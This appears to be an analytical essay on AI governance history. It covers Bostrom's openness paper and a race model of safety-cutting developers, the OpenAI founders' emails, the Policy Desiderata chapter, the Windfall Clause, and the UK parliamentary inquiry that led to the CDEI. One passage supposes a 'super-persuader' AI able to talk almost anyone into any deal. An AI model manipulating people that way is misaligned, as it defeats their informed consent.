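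A long lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use the extra time for safety. If the leader is reckless, openness might even help by letting a more careful rival catch up. Bostrom warned in a note that most groups will think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-conscious whether they are or not, so a developer's belief that it should be the one to keep secrets is weak evidence that it should.

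Bostrom's last assumption was that, among many close rivals, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If, hypothetically, each rival independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. Real rivals are not independent, since a law or an agreement could restrain all of them, but he thought agreement would get harder as their number grew.

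### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled part of this worry mathematically two years before OpenAI was founded. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

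Because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, µ represents how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, the more capable team will usually win whatever the others do, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking fewer precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that reduces its safety is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

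Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, whose capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. The result depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** The equilibrium is *s* = µ/(*en*) = 2/2 = 1. Both teams take full precautions, and the stronger one wins without any risk of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) = *c*/2, so the teams choose 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% risk of disaster.
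- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team sets its safety at the gap between them divided by *e*, which is 0.3. It wins with a 70% risk of disaster.

When both teams' capabilities are known, the stronger team has a score of 1.2. The weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. If the stronger team were any more careful, the weaker team could overtake it while still taking some precautions, and would prefer that to losing.

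The average risk over all possible capabilities is 0 when the teams know nothing, 1/3 when each knows only its own capability and 5/12 when both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the teams can see each other's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close behind. But more knowledge makes some races safer. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, a leader who knew both could take full precautions without losing the race, while a leader who knew only its own capability would accept a 5% risk.

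The formulas give these average risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that sharing more information could help when both enmity and the importance of capability were low.

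The model has no variable for openness, so applying it to openness requires assumptions about which variables would change. Openness about capabilities would give teams more information about each other, and Bostrom cited the model to show that this could be dangerous. Sharing code would presumably narrow the gaps in capability, which corresponds to a lower µ. If two fully informed teams start from *e* = 1 and µ = 2, halving µ raises the average risk from 42% to 67%. But Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, *e*. With full information, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to *e*, so if openness halved *e* as well, the risk would return to 42%. The model can therefore be used to argue for or against openness, depending on how much sharing reduces enmity.

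It also assumes that all the teams judge the risk correctly, whereas a real developer may mistakenly believe that its system is safe. It leaves out government and lets each team choose its precautions only once. Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption of complete ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. It is less realistic now that developers can test one another's released systems.

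### Replies in favour of openness

Musk argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Many people at AI safety organizations also feared concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, FLI co-founder Krakovna (2016) considered this fear justified. Bostrom agreed that openness would make one developer less likely to monopolize the benefits, but he was unsure who would gain instead. If computing power were scarce, openness would favour governments and companies that could already afford it.

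If one last idea were missing, however, openness could favour a very small group. Bostrom illustrated this with a formula. Suppose an AI needs three key ideas and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within a certain time. A group of ten then has about a 65% chance of finding each. If everybody works in secret, the group is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have already published two of the ideas, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third.

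Supporters of openness also want outsiders to check AI systems for danger. Bostrom took this seriously because he thought developers could more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, which they can test. But outsiders can examine a system without everyone receiving a copy, so he favoured partial openness, in which outside researchers work on safety and supervise a developer's plans. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) wanted open-source AI and overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale projects. His position has one clear advantage over Bostrom's, because a developer who chooses its outside reviewers can admit only friendly ones.

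Altman expected that many AI systems in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. Bostrom replied that systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that having many AIs would not keep any of them under human control. Attack may also be easier than defence. If a destructive microbe were cheap to engineer and very expensive to protect against, spreading the ability to make it would make its release more likely. This objection is much weaker for software, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so openness could help defenders in computer security while also helping attackers in biology.

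Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers would be open at first and stop when advanced AI was close. Early publication has little downside if the information would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and securing such a promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

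### The emails between OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders discussed the same compromise within weeks of announcing their organization, after reading *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that Scott Siskind published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015 under the name Scott Alexander. Siskind imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download and run them before the tests are finished. Siskind accepted that OpenAI's approach made more sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He thought it reckless if AI might go from animal-level to superhuman intelligence in a very short time, which he called a "hard takeoff".

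On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay. He called open-sourcing AI no "panacea" for safety and warned that it might increase the risk to the world, according to a court document transcribed by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails in *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied to Musk the same day. He summarized the essay's argument and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they approached advanced AI. He thought the name OpenAI meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", with Altman and a fourth founder, Greg Brockman, copied.

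This is very strong evidence that the essay prompted the discussion, since Sutskever was writing about it directly. It is weaker evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind, because he may already have planned to become less open. The founders also had competitive reasons for secrecy. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, also had reason to discourage a competitor from attracting researchers with promises of openness.

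Bostrom's paper probably played no part in the exchange. It was public by August 2016, when Krakovna mentioned it, but Sutskever could have read it in time only if it was circulating by January 2 of that year. In the 2016 version, Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments or discussion, but none of OpenAI's. His book *Superintelligence* is a more plausible influence. Siskind called his own scenario "more Bostromian" than OpenAI's and urged people to read the book, which Musk had publicly endorsed.

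The emails became public after Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed its founding promises and become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" to argue that Musk had known the mission didn't require open-sourcing advanced AI. The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. At the 2026 trial, Stuart Russell testified as an expert for Musk's side. According to Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he told the court that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very big advantage, an assumption that also underlies the race model.

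OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less, and it did so with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. An email from 2016 can't fully explain this change, because OpenAI, by its own account, realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and investors generally expect a company to keep something that its competitors can't have for free.

### Who used the paper

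People in the AI safety community read the paper soon after it came out. Krakovna called it "thorough", and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critique on a discussion forum, recommended it alongside Siskind's essay. The database EconPapers, which mainly covers economics, counts 14 citations of the paper's published version but probably misses many others.

The paper shows less sign of having influenced governments. The University of Oxford listed it among six pieces of research behind its impact case study on FHI, but didn't connect it to any policy. Oxford instead based its claims about parliamentary recommendations on testimony, written evidence and a remark by Dafoe. Universities had good reason to mention any official who had used their research, so the omission is some evidence that the paper didn't influence policy. Comments from DeepMind's founders show that people who decided what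 to publish paid attention to Bostrom, but not that he changed their decisions.

### The argument and open-weight models

By 2025 and 2026 much of the debate about openness was about open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run and alter the model, even if the training data remain secret. Bostrom did not treat weights as a separate kind of openness, yet releasing them can shrink a developer's lead more than releasing code does. He expected differences in computing power to keep some developers ahead after they had shared their algorithms. But a company that releases weights also gives away the product of the computing power it used for training, so a rival that could never have afforded to train the model can start from the finished version.

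Open weights also complicate the plan to be open early and closed later. A company can keep its next model secret, but it can't recall copies of the last one, or reliably correct them all if researchers later discover a dangerous use.

How much open models threaten a leader's ability to pause depends on how far the best of them are behind the best closed models. A leader that paused for Bostrom's six months of safety work would stay ahead of open models if the gap were a year, but probably not if it were three months. A policy based on his reasoning would therefore be strictest about models near the frontier and more relaxed about weaker ones, unless a weaker model had some especially dangerous ability. It would also encourage companies to share safety techniques, whether or not they released their weights.

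Keeping model weights closed would not by itself give anyone time to pause, because companies can also race in secret. OpenAI's 2025 provision for relaxing its safeguards in response to a less careful rival applies whether or not the rival publishes anything. Bostrom had shown how openness could shorten a leader's advantage, but a close race between secretive companies leaves just as little time for safety, and outsiders are less likely to notice which precautions the companies have skipped.

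## The Oxford paper on policy for superintelligent AI

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn circulated *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They asked what governments and others should want from AI policy if machines were going to become far more intelligent than people. They listed "desiderata", or desirable features, that would deserve more weight in such a world than they get today, but proposed no law or treaty. A revised version became a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2020.

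The chapter's text dates from 2018. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary on a discussion forum, describes the main changes from the first version. The phrase "vector field", the name of the authors' method, moved into the title and became much more prominent in the text. The "Mode" section became "Process", and its single desideratum, "Responsibility and wisdom", became three. The reader guessed that people had kept mistaking the first version for a defence of particular values.

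The abstract also became more cautious. The 2016 version said superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century", but the 2018 version called it a "speculative prospect" and dropped the list of intended readers, which had included states, AI companies, investors and NGOs.

### How the vector field works

In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how superintelligence should shift the views of someone who holds it. Bostrom and colleagues use *X* for the emphasis a person thinks states should give to a goal today, such as economic equality, and *Y* for the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances, the person should favor an emphasis of *f*(*X*), where *f* depends on *Y*. The function might add the same amount to everyone's *X*,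 or it might change which kinds of inequality matter.

The approach is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and one would have to work through each ideology separately. The paper also leaves out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to attack.

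The paper's desideratum of "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity, shows how its method works. If AI made the world enormously rich, many good causes would cost only a tiny share of the world's income. Whether the people in control spent anything on these causes would then matter much more than how generous they were beyond that.

One of the paper's examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year. Paying it to all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. A social democrat who would spend up to 30% of world output on such an income could support it once the world economy had grown to about 12.5 times its 2017 size. A believer in small government who would spend at most 2% could support it once the economy had grown to about 188 times that size. Growth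 therefore moves both of them toward the same policy, though they would still disagree about taxes.

Much depends on how fast output grows. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate a world with a constant population would need more than 260 years to increase its output 188-fold. The paper cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thought output might double every year or even every month once machines were as intelligent as people.

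The pattern also doesn't hold for anyone whose *X* is exactly zero. The paper acknowledged this with the example of a planner who cares slightly about farm animals and would ban factory farming once society was rich enough. A planner who didn't care at all would never ban it. Similarly, someone who thinks all redistribution is theft has no reason to accept the guaranteed income, however cheap it becomes.

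### The four groups

Bostrom and colleagues derived twelve desiderata, which they arranged in four groups:

| Group | Special circumstance | What should get more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous potential gains, perhaps within living people's lifetimes | Fast progress toward safe superintelligence |
| Efficiency | A real risk of extinction | AI safety |
| Efficiency | Races between developers, and weapons that almost anyone could build | "Conditional stabilization": drastic controls if only they can prevent a catastrophe |
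| Efficiency | Very rapid change | Political order |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Some benefit for everyone |
| Allocation | Vast wealth | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| Allocation | Sudden shifts in wealth and power | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds that may have feelings | Preventing their mistreatment |
| Population | Digital minds that can multiply quickly | Coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
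| Process | Unfamiliar and technical problems | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles |
| Process | Events that move faster than treaties | Speed and decisiveness |
| Process | Norms that may stop working | Adaptability |

The case for AI safety is the strongest in the efficiency group. Everyone dying would be a bad outcome under almost any set of values, so anyone who thinks the risk is substantial should want more work on reducing it. The case for speed applies to fewer people because, as in Bostrom's paper on openness, it depends on how much someone cares about people alive now compared with future generations. People who care mostly about the next few years might even prefer to postpone superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could be dangerous.

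Conditional stabilization is more contentious. Superintelligence might lead to the invention of a cheap device that could destroy humanity, and stopping people from building it might take a world authority, intensive global surveillance or the suppression of scientific knowledge. Such measures are hard to reject if the only alternative is catastrophe, but somebody has to prepare them in advance and could then use them when no catastrophe threatened. The authors warned that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. Their argument therefore justifies using these powers in an emergency more clearly than it justifies having them ready. The reader who summarized the paper wrote that global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it".

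The allocation argument begins with the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk of extinction, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. This may persuade opponents of redistribution whom the appeal to epsilon-magnanimity could not persuade, since many of them think it wrong to endanger others without their consent. But they might conclude that she should be able to refuse the risk altogether. Another problem is that she can be compensated only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

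The authors also appealed to self-interest. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most people would gain from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, much as they gain from insurance. The same applies to power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. This argument weakens as the likely winners become clear, since a company that is confident of winning has little reason to insure against losing.

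Continuity is the least neutral desideratum. It is meant to limit both the concentration of wealth and power and what the authors called "permutation", in which today's rich and powerful change places with others. The rich and powerful have good reason to fear permutation, but the authors conceded that the poor could expect to gain if everyone swapped places at random. They replied that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not a different set of rich people. That is a fair reply on behalf of egalitarians, but it gives a poor country no self-interested reason to want continuity.

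The two population desiderata concern minds that run on computers. If such minds can suffer, developers might create and mistreat huge numbers of them during training without noticing, because software has no face or voice to show distress. Because the numbers could be so large, even someone who is unsure whether software can feel anything has reason for care.

Copying digital minds would be a problem even if nobody mistreated the copies. If a country with 50 million voters gave digital minds the vote, anyone who could make 51 million copies of a like-minded program would control every election. The country would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people gain power by making copies. One version of the first option, suggested in the paper, would give each copy a share of its original's vote, so that copying gains nothing. The argument is sound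 for any society that treats digital minds as citizens, though no society is close to doing so.

The least informative desideratum in the process group is wise and knowledgeable government, since nearly everyone already wants that and the disagreement is about who would provide it. The case for adaptability is more specific. The authors imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A person's consent would then no longer show that a deal was acceptable, and the law might have to require that the person also have an AI adviser. This is a good reason to expect that some norms will need to change, but adaptability would also make it easier for a government to remove protections.

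### The Windfall Clause

The allocation argument led to a proposal for a contract, which Bostrom first suggested and GovAI developed, according to *Windfall clause*, an entry in an online reference work. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. They suggested counting profits as a windfall once they reached about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A separate body would distribute the money.

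Their example has four brackets, which work like those of an income tax:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects gross world product to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than 10% of its profit.

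Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each. If it went only to the poorest billion, they would get $488 each, which could make a real difference to them but is far short of a guaranteed income of $40,000. O'Keefe and colleagues did not expect the clause to solve the problem alone. They also found that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing firm with profits high enough to incur any obligation. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product.

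A company might sign because it would probably never have to pay. American directors must act in their company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, allow only "reasonable" donations. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compared the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a normal form of pay at the time but eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

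For a company with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060, they estimated the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. They discounted future payments by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method for a 10% discount rate, gives about $1.1 billion. Either cost might be acceptable to a very large company if signing made it easier to recruit researchers or made a government less likely to seize its assets.

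The last motive has a precedent. After making huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, a Belgian mining company feared nationalization, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

O'Keefe and colleagues also considered how signatories might cheat. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover subsidiaries. It could sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Competition for investors is harder to deal with, because investors would earn more from an equally promising company that had not signed. Setting low rates at first would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it. They also warned that time was limited, because the promise becomes more expensive once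 a company has a clear prospect of windfall profits. They were "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause at all, but thought it deserved further study.

No AI company appears to have adopted the clause by October 2026. OpenAI came closest with its "capped-profit" structure, which it set up before the report came out. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Unlike the clause, this cap depended on each investor's return rather than the company's share of the world economy. OpenAI knew about the proposal, since it helped fund the report and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address as his contact.

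OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that does not in itself limit what shareholders can earn. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, in the campaign's view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, but the duty does not require the company to give away any particular share of its profits.

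### Objections to the paper

It is unclear who was supposed to use the original paper. The reader who summarized it was "not quite sure" of its goal and suspected that Bostrom, who was starting a policy group with Dafoe, had simply written down the obvious implications of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and colleagues answered that their criteria could help anyone, including companies and research funders, judge a proposal, and that concrete proposals would have to suit particular actors. This is reasonable for a philosophy chapter, but the twelve criteria don't give a minister a specific decision to make.

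The paper also assumed, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would arrive this century. It cited surveys in which most machine learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and invited anyone who disagreed to treat the chapter as an intellectual exercise. This is a good defence of the reasoning, since an "if-then" claim can be true even if its condition is never met, but a weaker defence of spending political effort on the conclusions now. Some of the conclusions don't depend on superintelligence, however. The reader thought the allocation and process sections would apply to any technological revolution, and a government that expected AI only to transform the economy could still worry about sudden concentrations of wealth.

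The demand for speed is harder to reconcile with democracy. The paper called for societies to be able to change their constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty. But countries often make constitutional change slow so that opponents have time to organize. A government that can rewrite the constitution in a week can also use that power to abolish elections. The 2018 version offered an alternative: slowing AI down enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up. That would avoid the conflict, but it would require rival developers and countries to slow down together.

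Democracy is also missing from the list of twelve desiderata. The paper names legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability as principles that AI might undermine, but the list includes none of them. This is partly because the method selects only what should get more weight than it does today. But if AI could help a regime rule without public support, accountability would seem to qualify. The paper says only that some existing principles might need more protection than usual, while others might have to be dropped.

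### Whether governments used it

There is no good evidence that the paper influenced any government's policy. The University of Oxford listed both the chapter and the Windfall Clause report among the research behind its case study on FHI, but did not credit either with changing a policy or name a company that had adopted the clause. As with the openness paper, this omission is some evidence against influence. The chapter had only just come out when the period covered by the case study ended, but the working paper had been public for four years. Unusual terms such as "epsilon-magnanimity" would also be easy to recognize in an official document, and Oxford did not point to any document that used them.

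Bostrom and colleagues cited reports on AI by the White House and by committees of both houses of the British parliament. The clearest use of their paper is in the Windfall Clause report, where O'Keefe and colleagues quoted a long passage on the dangers of rapid change. Bostrom's coauthors Dafoe and Flynn were among that report's six authors.

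## The proposal for a standing UK body on AI

In 2016 several people asked British MPs to back a permanent body on AI. The MPs recommended one, and in 2018 the government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Oxford and Cambridge have both claimed some of the credit.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March 2016 because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. One of the inquiry's four questions was how to address the social, legal and ethical issues. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

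### What the MPs heard

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price wrote in a personal capacity and only about the long term. He borrowed a joke from I. J. Good, who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Someone had once estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the economy. Good suggested that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could cause a loss instead.

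Price expected companies to keep moving toward such machines because every step would be profitable, but nobody could tell how many steps were left. He thought this made a single decisive intervention impractical, so he asked instead for "a standing body of some kind" under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, to monitor the field, advise on it, and keep technologists, academics and policy-makers working together. He wanted it to focus explicitly on long-term issues from the beginning, so that short-term concerns would not always push them aside.

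The explicit focus was the most distinctive and most debatable part of his proposal. A body that dealt only with machines that might be decades away could easily have lost ministers' interest. Price's colleagues Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued, in a 2019 paper that the University of Cambridge lists among CFI's research, that policy should not treat short-term and long-term risks separately.

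According to the committee, FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project suggested in a joint submission that a "Warnock-Style" commission would make the best use of British expertise. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and Britain later created an authority to regulate fertility treatment. The comparison was attractive because British scientists and politicians generally regard that episode as a success.

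Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May (*Oral evidence*, 2016). He told the MPs that the average expert in several surveys gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He advised them not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. But rules tend to stick once made, so he wanted any new ones to remain sensible even if AI became radically more capable. He also wanted more research on how to check what a learning system was doing. He would have considered such work premature for most technologies, but he thought it was worth starting early on AI because it might change society so much.

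The witnesses just before him had been much less concerned. Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said nobody in the room would be troubled by a machine takeover in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, a roboticist, warned that science fiction could distract the MPs from jobs and growth. Yet Jennings also wanted a new body, even though he did not share FHI's worries about advanced AI. He praised the Warnock inquiry as a model and said the country needed a national forum for AI's ethical issues.

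Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, then asked Cotton-Barratt whether the country needed a council for AI ethics as well as the one the government was already planning for data science ethics. Cotton-Barratt replied that data science used many of the same algorithms as AI, and that data science ethics might be "about the right level of foundation for it now". He thought the question might need revisiting in a few years.

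### What the committee recommended

The MPs published their report on 12 October 2016. They thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation but recommended a "standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence", based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", establish principles, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The MPs wanted it to include lawyers, philosophers, scientists, companies, NGOs and members of the public.

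Just before this recommendation, the MPs cited Cotton-Barratt, the joint submission and Nesta, a British innovation foundation. They noted in a footnote that the group Future Advocacy had made the same point as the joint submission. Geoff Mulgan, Nesta's chief executive, had published his proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened. The MPs also quoted his complaint that it was "no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

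The report cited Price near the start, for the uncontroversial point that general AI did not yet exist, but did not mention him in its discussion of governance.

| Proposal or body | Date | Where it would sit | Subject or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesta's Machine Intelligence Commission | February 2016 | – | Powers similar to those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution |
| Price's standing body | April 2016 | Under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Long-term future of AI |
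| Joint submission's commission | By May 2016 | – | Warnock's inquiry into IVF |
| Committee's standing Commission | October 2016 | Alan Turing Institute | Social, ethical and legal implications of AI |
| CDEI | 2018 | Government | Responsible use of data and AI |

The committee also had a model in its own earlier report on big data, which had recommended a Council of Data Ethics. The government had agreed and was setting up the council inside the Alan Turing Institute. The MPs proposed putting the AI commission there too and said it should coordinate closely with the council. Even if nobody from an AI safety organization had written to them, they could have arrived at something similar by repeating a recommendation the government had just accepted.

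### Oxford's claim

The University of Oxford wrote in its case study that Cotton-Barratt's testimony had "informed" the recommendation. The case study misdated the testimony to 24 March 2016, two days after the inquiry opened and two months before he gave it. The mistake doesn't affect the substance of the claim, and the REF panels would have had no reason to notice it because they were not meant to check sources.

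The testimony meets the obvious necessary conditions for having influenced the report. All five MPs who approved the report on 13 September had attended the session in May, and they cited the witness repeatedly. But it is hard to credit him with the recommendation itself, because when Warman, an MP, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, the witness said in effect that it probably didn't yet.

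Cotton-Barratt's influence is easier to see in the MPs' reasons for proposing the commission. He had told them that Britain was "world-leading" in studying the implications of AI and had "the intellectual leadership". In their conclusions, the MPs called Britain "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI" and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". They almost certainly took both phrases from him, since they had attributed them to him a few pages earlier. In the report's summary, they argued that Britain needed a coordinated approach to harness this expertise, and proposed the commission to provide it.

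The joint submission had also connected British expertise to a commission, so it is the most likely influence on the text, though FHI shares the credit with its three co-signatories. Oxford's case study didn't mention the submission, which would have supported the claim better than the testimony did. But Future Advocacy had made the same suggestion and Nesta had published a similar one, so without the joint submission the MPs would probably still have recommended the commission and justified it differently.

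Oxford had described its role more neutrally at the time. In October 2016 the Oxford Martin School (2016) announced that its academics had contributed to the report and named FHI among those who gave evidence. It also mentioned Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years.

### Cambridge's claim

The University of Cambridge claimed that the committee had "agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body", but the paragraph it cited names the joint submission and Nesta, not Price. The MPs may have had him in mind anyway. Like him, they used the word "standing", but that is an ordinary word in Westminster for anything permanent. They left out the distinctive parts of his proposal, which were the explicit focus on the long term and the body's place under the chief scientific adviser. They came closest to his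 concerns when they asked for advice on limits to AI's progression, though he had not asked for any limits.

The claim also has trouble meeting the REF's requirement that research, not just researchers, contribute to the impact. The earliest of the seven publications listed in Cambridge's case study is from 2018, so none of them can have influenced the committee's 2016 report. Price could draw on years of thinking about the subject, but his submission was expert advice, not a finding from any of the listed papers.

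Cambridge has a stronger case for influence on the CDEI. CFI researchers argued for a new body in evidence to a House of Lords committee and had several discussions with civil servants. The team designing the CDEI at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport consulted them several times. Cora Govett, a deputy director at the department, wrote in a testimonial that CFI, and Cave especially, gave her team "critical help" in its early work to establish the need for the new body. She added that Cave had "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work". She also wrote that he and his colleagues had taken part in roundtables and contributed to a discussion paper on targeting.

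Govett's letter supports the claim that CFI influenced how the CDEI began its work, and it is better evidence than most requested testimonials. Her team was creating the centre, so she was in a position to know who had helped, and she described specific tasks that a merely polite letter could have left out.

Govett's comments give less support to Cambridge's more specific claim that CFI was "partly responsible" for putting AI governance in the CDEI's remit. She credited Cave with helping to identify the ethical challenges of AI, but she did not say that her department would otherwise have left AI out. Leaving it out would have been strange, because the government had already promised in its 2017 Industrial Strategy to lead the world in the "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", and, as Cotton-Barratt had pointed out, the two fields shared many of their algorithms. Cambridge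 itself acknowledged that CFI was "one of many organisations lobbying for this new form of governance".

### Other influences on the government

The committee's recommendation did not lead directly to the CDEI. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016) records a letter from the Alan Turing Institute about the proposed commission, dated nine days after the report, and a government response on 16 January 2017. The standing commission never opened at the institute. The following year, the government created the CDEI as its own advisory body, covering a broader subject.

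By then the national academies were also involved. The Royal Society's *Consultation response* (2016) reports that Peter Donnelly, who chaired the society's machine learning project, wrote to the committee's chair in April 2016, the same month as Price. The Royal Society and the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, were running a joint project on data governance. The British Academy (2017) reported that three days after the government's response, the project's co-chairs, Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation for AI.

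This shows that the academies had access and were following the subject closely, but not that they caused the CDEI's creation. They were well placed to influence it, because ministers were used to taking their advice and a project on data governance was closer to the CDEI's eventual remit than Price's proposal had been. CFI may still have contributed, since officials could have taken the general idea from one source and the early work programme from another.

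Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, place the CDEI's creation in a period of growing concern about the harms of social media and algorithms. Their passage on the founding mentions no AI safety organization. They wrote the history for GovAI, an offshoot of FHI, so they had no obvious reason to play down FHI's role. But they cover the founding in a single sentence, which leaves little room to credit anyone.

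### What became of the CDEI

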